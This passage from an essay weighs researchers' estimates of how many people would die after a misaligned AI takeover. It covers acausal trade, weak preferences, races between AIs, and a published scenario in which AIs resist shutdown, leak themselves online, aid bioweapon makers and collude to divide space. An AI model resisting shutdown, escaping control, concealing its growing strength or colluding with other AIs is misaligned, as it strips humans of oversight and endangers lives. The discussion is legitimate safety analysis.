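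But one of Greenblatt's critics pointed out that humans are a single example. They evolved in groups where kindness was often an advantage, and an AI's training is very different. Still, most of the writing an AI learns from is by people who care about other people, which makes Greenblatt's guess more plausible than it would be for an alien mind. But an AI could learn to describe kindness without being kind, and one that had taken over would already have disregarded much of what people wanted.

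A stranger reason for an AI to spare people is the chance of a reward. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept its makers alive. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate predict each other's behaviour and act as though they had made a deal. In Christiano's example, people who kept control of their AIs simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward any that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare the people around it.

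This reason could be enough even if the AI thought it was very unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a million, and the reward for sparing people would be worth 1 per cent of everything it could otherwise get. The expected reward is then 1 part in 100 million, ten times the billionth it might give up to spare them.

Soares objects that somebody still has to want this enough to pay for it, and that rich strangers could spend their money on many other things. Buyers might also prefer stored copies of people to living ones. One commenter argued that an AI would do best to scan everyone and keep the files, because it could sell those to the widest range of customers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something that people consider about as bad as death.

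Greenblatt gets more of his hope from this kind of trade than from the AI's own care, in a ratio of about 60 to 40, which is uncomfortable because nobody has observed such a trade. A reader who gives the trade no weight would put the chance that the AI cares slightly about people at 35 per cent. The same calculation then gives a 68 per cent chance of extinction and expected deaths of 80 per cent. One of his readers put the chance at 10 to 15 per cent even with the trade included, which gives expected deaths of around 93 per cent.

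### A weak preference might not be enough

An AI could prefer that people live and still let them die. A commenter on the notes compared this to somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person likes apples, but buys peaches whenever there is a choice, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

The commenter argues that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, and an AI might prefer the galaxy to sparing people. The amounts involved make this a serious problem. Another reader gave the example of an AI that dislikes each human death by 1 unit and values each extra star at 1,000 units. To that AI, killing 8 billion people is as bad as losing 8 million stars. If there are 20 billion galaxies within reach, with 100 billion stars in each, a month's delay loses about 30 billion stars, so the AI would be willing to wait about 11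 minutes to spare everyone.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI would give up a small share of its resources however rich it turned out to be. He says even fairly utilitarian people, who want to do as much good as possible overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Many people think it is wrong to kill somebody for their property, regardless of how big the universe is.

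Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to ignore how much was at stake, because such an AI would be bad at many other tasks. That objection works against an AI that is merely careless with large numbers. It works less well against an AI that has a rule about how to treat others, or one whose wants tail off as Thornley and MacAskill propose, since the 8 billion units could then easily determine its choice. Greenblatt's 85 per cent depends on which kind of preference an AI gets from training, which is an open question.

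### Impatience, error and races

Greenblatt's estimate of the delay assumes that the AI is patient. If it instead valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4 per cent of the total value by delaying its whole expansion by a month. That is four times the 0.1 per cent that Greenblatt counts as caring a lot. He points out that such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover that took years, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

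An AI might also intend to save people but neglect to do it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never handle tiny priorities well when these need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would probably do better, but he doesn't rule out this failure.

A race between AIs could be worse, because a delay that barely affects an AI with no competitors can be ruinous to one that has them. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. Its industry ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rival's. That is more than three billion times the share a lone AI would lose from the same pause. If the industries doubled every month, the AI that paused would have an industry half the size of its rival's.

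In his 2023 comment, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs in such a conflict could let people die even if each of them cared about people. Going a couple of days faster hardly changes how much the AIs get in total, but it can change which of them gets it. They might also seize land and energy that people need because each fears losing a war.

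Greenblatt includes races in his 20 per cent chance that slight care isn't enough. Going by the table, doubling that chance would add only five percentage points to expected deaths, but that figure depends on some people surviving such failures. If slight care failed twice as often and everyone died whenever it did, the chance of extinction would be about 41 per cent.

An obvious solution would be for all the AIs to agree to wait. None of them would fall behind the others, and the total loss would still be tiny. But they would have difficulty trusting each other, since each would gain by secretly carrying on.

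### A scenario in which AIs make a deal

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how such an agreement might come about. It starts from the same premises as *AI 2027*, except that several American companies are close together in the race and the misaligned Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with Deep-2, China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

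By December 2027 the two AIs control large numbers of conventional weapons and are helping terrorists make biological ones. The AIs still think they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. Elara-3, an American AI that does share human aims, has more computing power and is improving faster.

So Deep-2 and Agent-4, the two misaligned AIs, offer Elara-3 a deal. They care little for Earth and will leave it alone if they can have most of space. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25, and Elara-3 keeps the other 25 for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs value this deal far more than a 10 per cent chance of getting everything, because they would probably get 75 per cent between them.

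They can't trust each other at first, so governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and inspect what is left. Meanwhile, the AIs design another AI to enforce the bargain. Humanity later settles its quarter of space.

People survive in this story because Elara-3, an AI that cares about them, still has enough power to bargain. It in effect gives up three-quarters of the universe in exchange for their safety. The story is a good example of how an offer from others can supply K, but a poor guide to what happens after a takeover, when nobody on the human side would have anything left to offer.

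The scenario's author writes that if the deal had failed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and started a world war. He says it is hard to tell which outcome is more likely, and he chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model.

### How violent a takeover might be

Greenblatt's figure of 25 per cent killed in the takeover itself is an average over outcomes ranging from a bloodless coup to the death of most people. Like Christiano, he expects more deaths if the AI is weak. Failed attempts could kill many people too. If there are many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic.

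Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the historical argument that coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers answered that an AI with robots, unlike a general, doesn't need a population to rule. Greenblatt replied that rulers whose income comes from minerals need few of their citizens either, and that indiscriminate killing still seldom helps them. Another reader objected that such rulers have to worry about sanctions.

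I think the readers have the stronger argument about motives, but Greenblatt also has an argument about timing. In *AI 2027*, killing people at the end hardly affected the AI's chance of keeping power, and killing them earlier would have provoked a dangerous response while the AI was quietly getting stronger. A patient AI might therefore kill few people while they could still hurt it and have little need to kill them afterwards, particularly if it could guard them with little effort.

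That wouldn't apply to an AI in a hurry. One reader worried that several misaligned AIs, each afraid that another would strike first, might choose a quick and risky plan such as provoking a nuclear war. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

### Why others expect nearly everyone to die

Soares rejects the 85 per cent figure. In his 2023 post he argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". The makers of a misaligned AI have by definition failed at that problem, so he sees little reason to expect that they succeeded at something nearly as hard.

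He and Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to satisfying that one. They still expect a bad outcome for humans, because the AI's other preferences would interfere. Just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that liked humans would probably want to change humans in some ways.

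The preference could also go wrong by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with examples that they don't offer as predictions. The AI might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, since they are the most numerous. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone to die. On another page of the book, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", although they say the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty.

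Their examples are a strong argument that slight care wouldn't give people a good future, but a weaker one that everyone would die, because people are still alive in several of them. Many more outcomes would keep existing people alive than would give them a life they would want, and Greenblatt's estimate is only about whether they stay alive. He agrees that people would lose control of the future, which Soares has said is the more important point.

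The underlying disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares is about how often training that fails to make an AI safe would still leave it with some respect for the people around it. Neither has evidence that settles this. Tests on today's AIs could show how they treat people who can still switch them off, but Soares would expect the same preferences to lead to different behavior once an AI had far more options.

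In a response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent of people, which is close to their figure but reached by a different route. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either almost everyone or almost no one. When he includes futures without a takeover, he gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between.

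He doesn't show how he gets from those figures to 89 per cent, but there is a simple way to do it. If a takeover happens in every case where more than 1 per cent die, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, expected deaths are

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89 per cent.

On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, so the calculation leaves out the possibility, which Greenblatt allows for, that a takeover kills nobody.

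Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. He doesn't think billions of people would do nothing while an AI's industry boiled the oceans, so either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that societies tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, and then collapse. The Zunghars are a fairly good example. He also doubts that the AI would calculate as coolly as Greenblatt assumes, because today's AIs often defy people when they are confused or have slipped into a malicious persona.

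Human resistance is a good reason to expect more deaths during a takeover. It matters less afterwards, because an AI that could defeat any revolt would not need to exterminate people to prevent one.

Levin also compares humanity to the passengers on an airliner. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a middling share. But passengers are all in one place when a plane crashes, while humanity is spread over every continent, so the comparison fits an overheated planet much better than a war or a disease. Disasters that strike scattered populations often kill a middling share. By Perdue's and Lattimore's estimates, about 30 per cent of the Zunghars survived, even with an army hunting them.

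### Alive, but not at home

Greenblatt warns that an AI that cared slightly about people might still boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people in shelters, which he counts as survival. Protecting the Earth would require a longer delay than sheltering people, so an AI might care enough to keep people alive but not enough to protect the Earth.

The cost of reach, C, protected hill villages from the king's soldiers, but it would work against people in remote places if an AI had to collect people to save them. Those who were hardest to find would be the last to reach a shelter. An AI with a large fleet of machines might find the extra effort negligible. But one that only wanted to keep most people alive, or enough of them to sell to an alien buyer, could fill its shelters from the cities and collect no one else.

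The Sentinelese would be especially hard to rescue, because they resist visitors and could catch diseases from them. A careful AI could presumably manage both problems, but it would have to care about these particular people and not just about keeping some humans alive. Even a successful rescue would take them from the only place they have ever lived, as Portman did to six Sentinelese in 1880.
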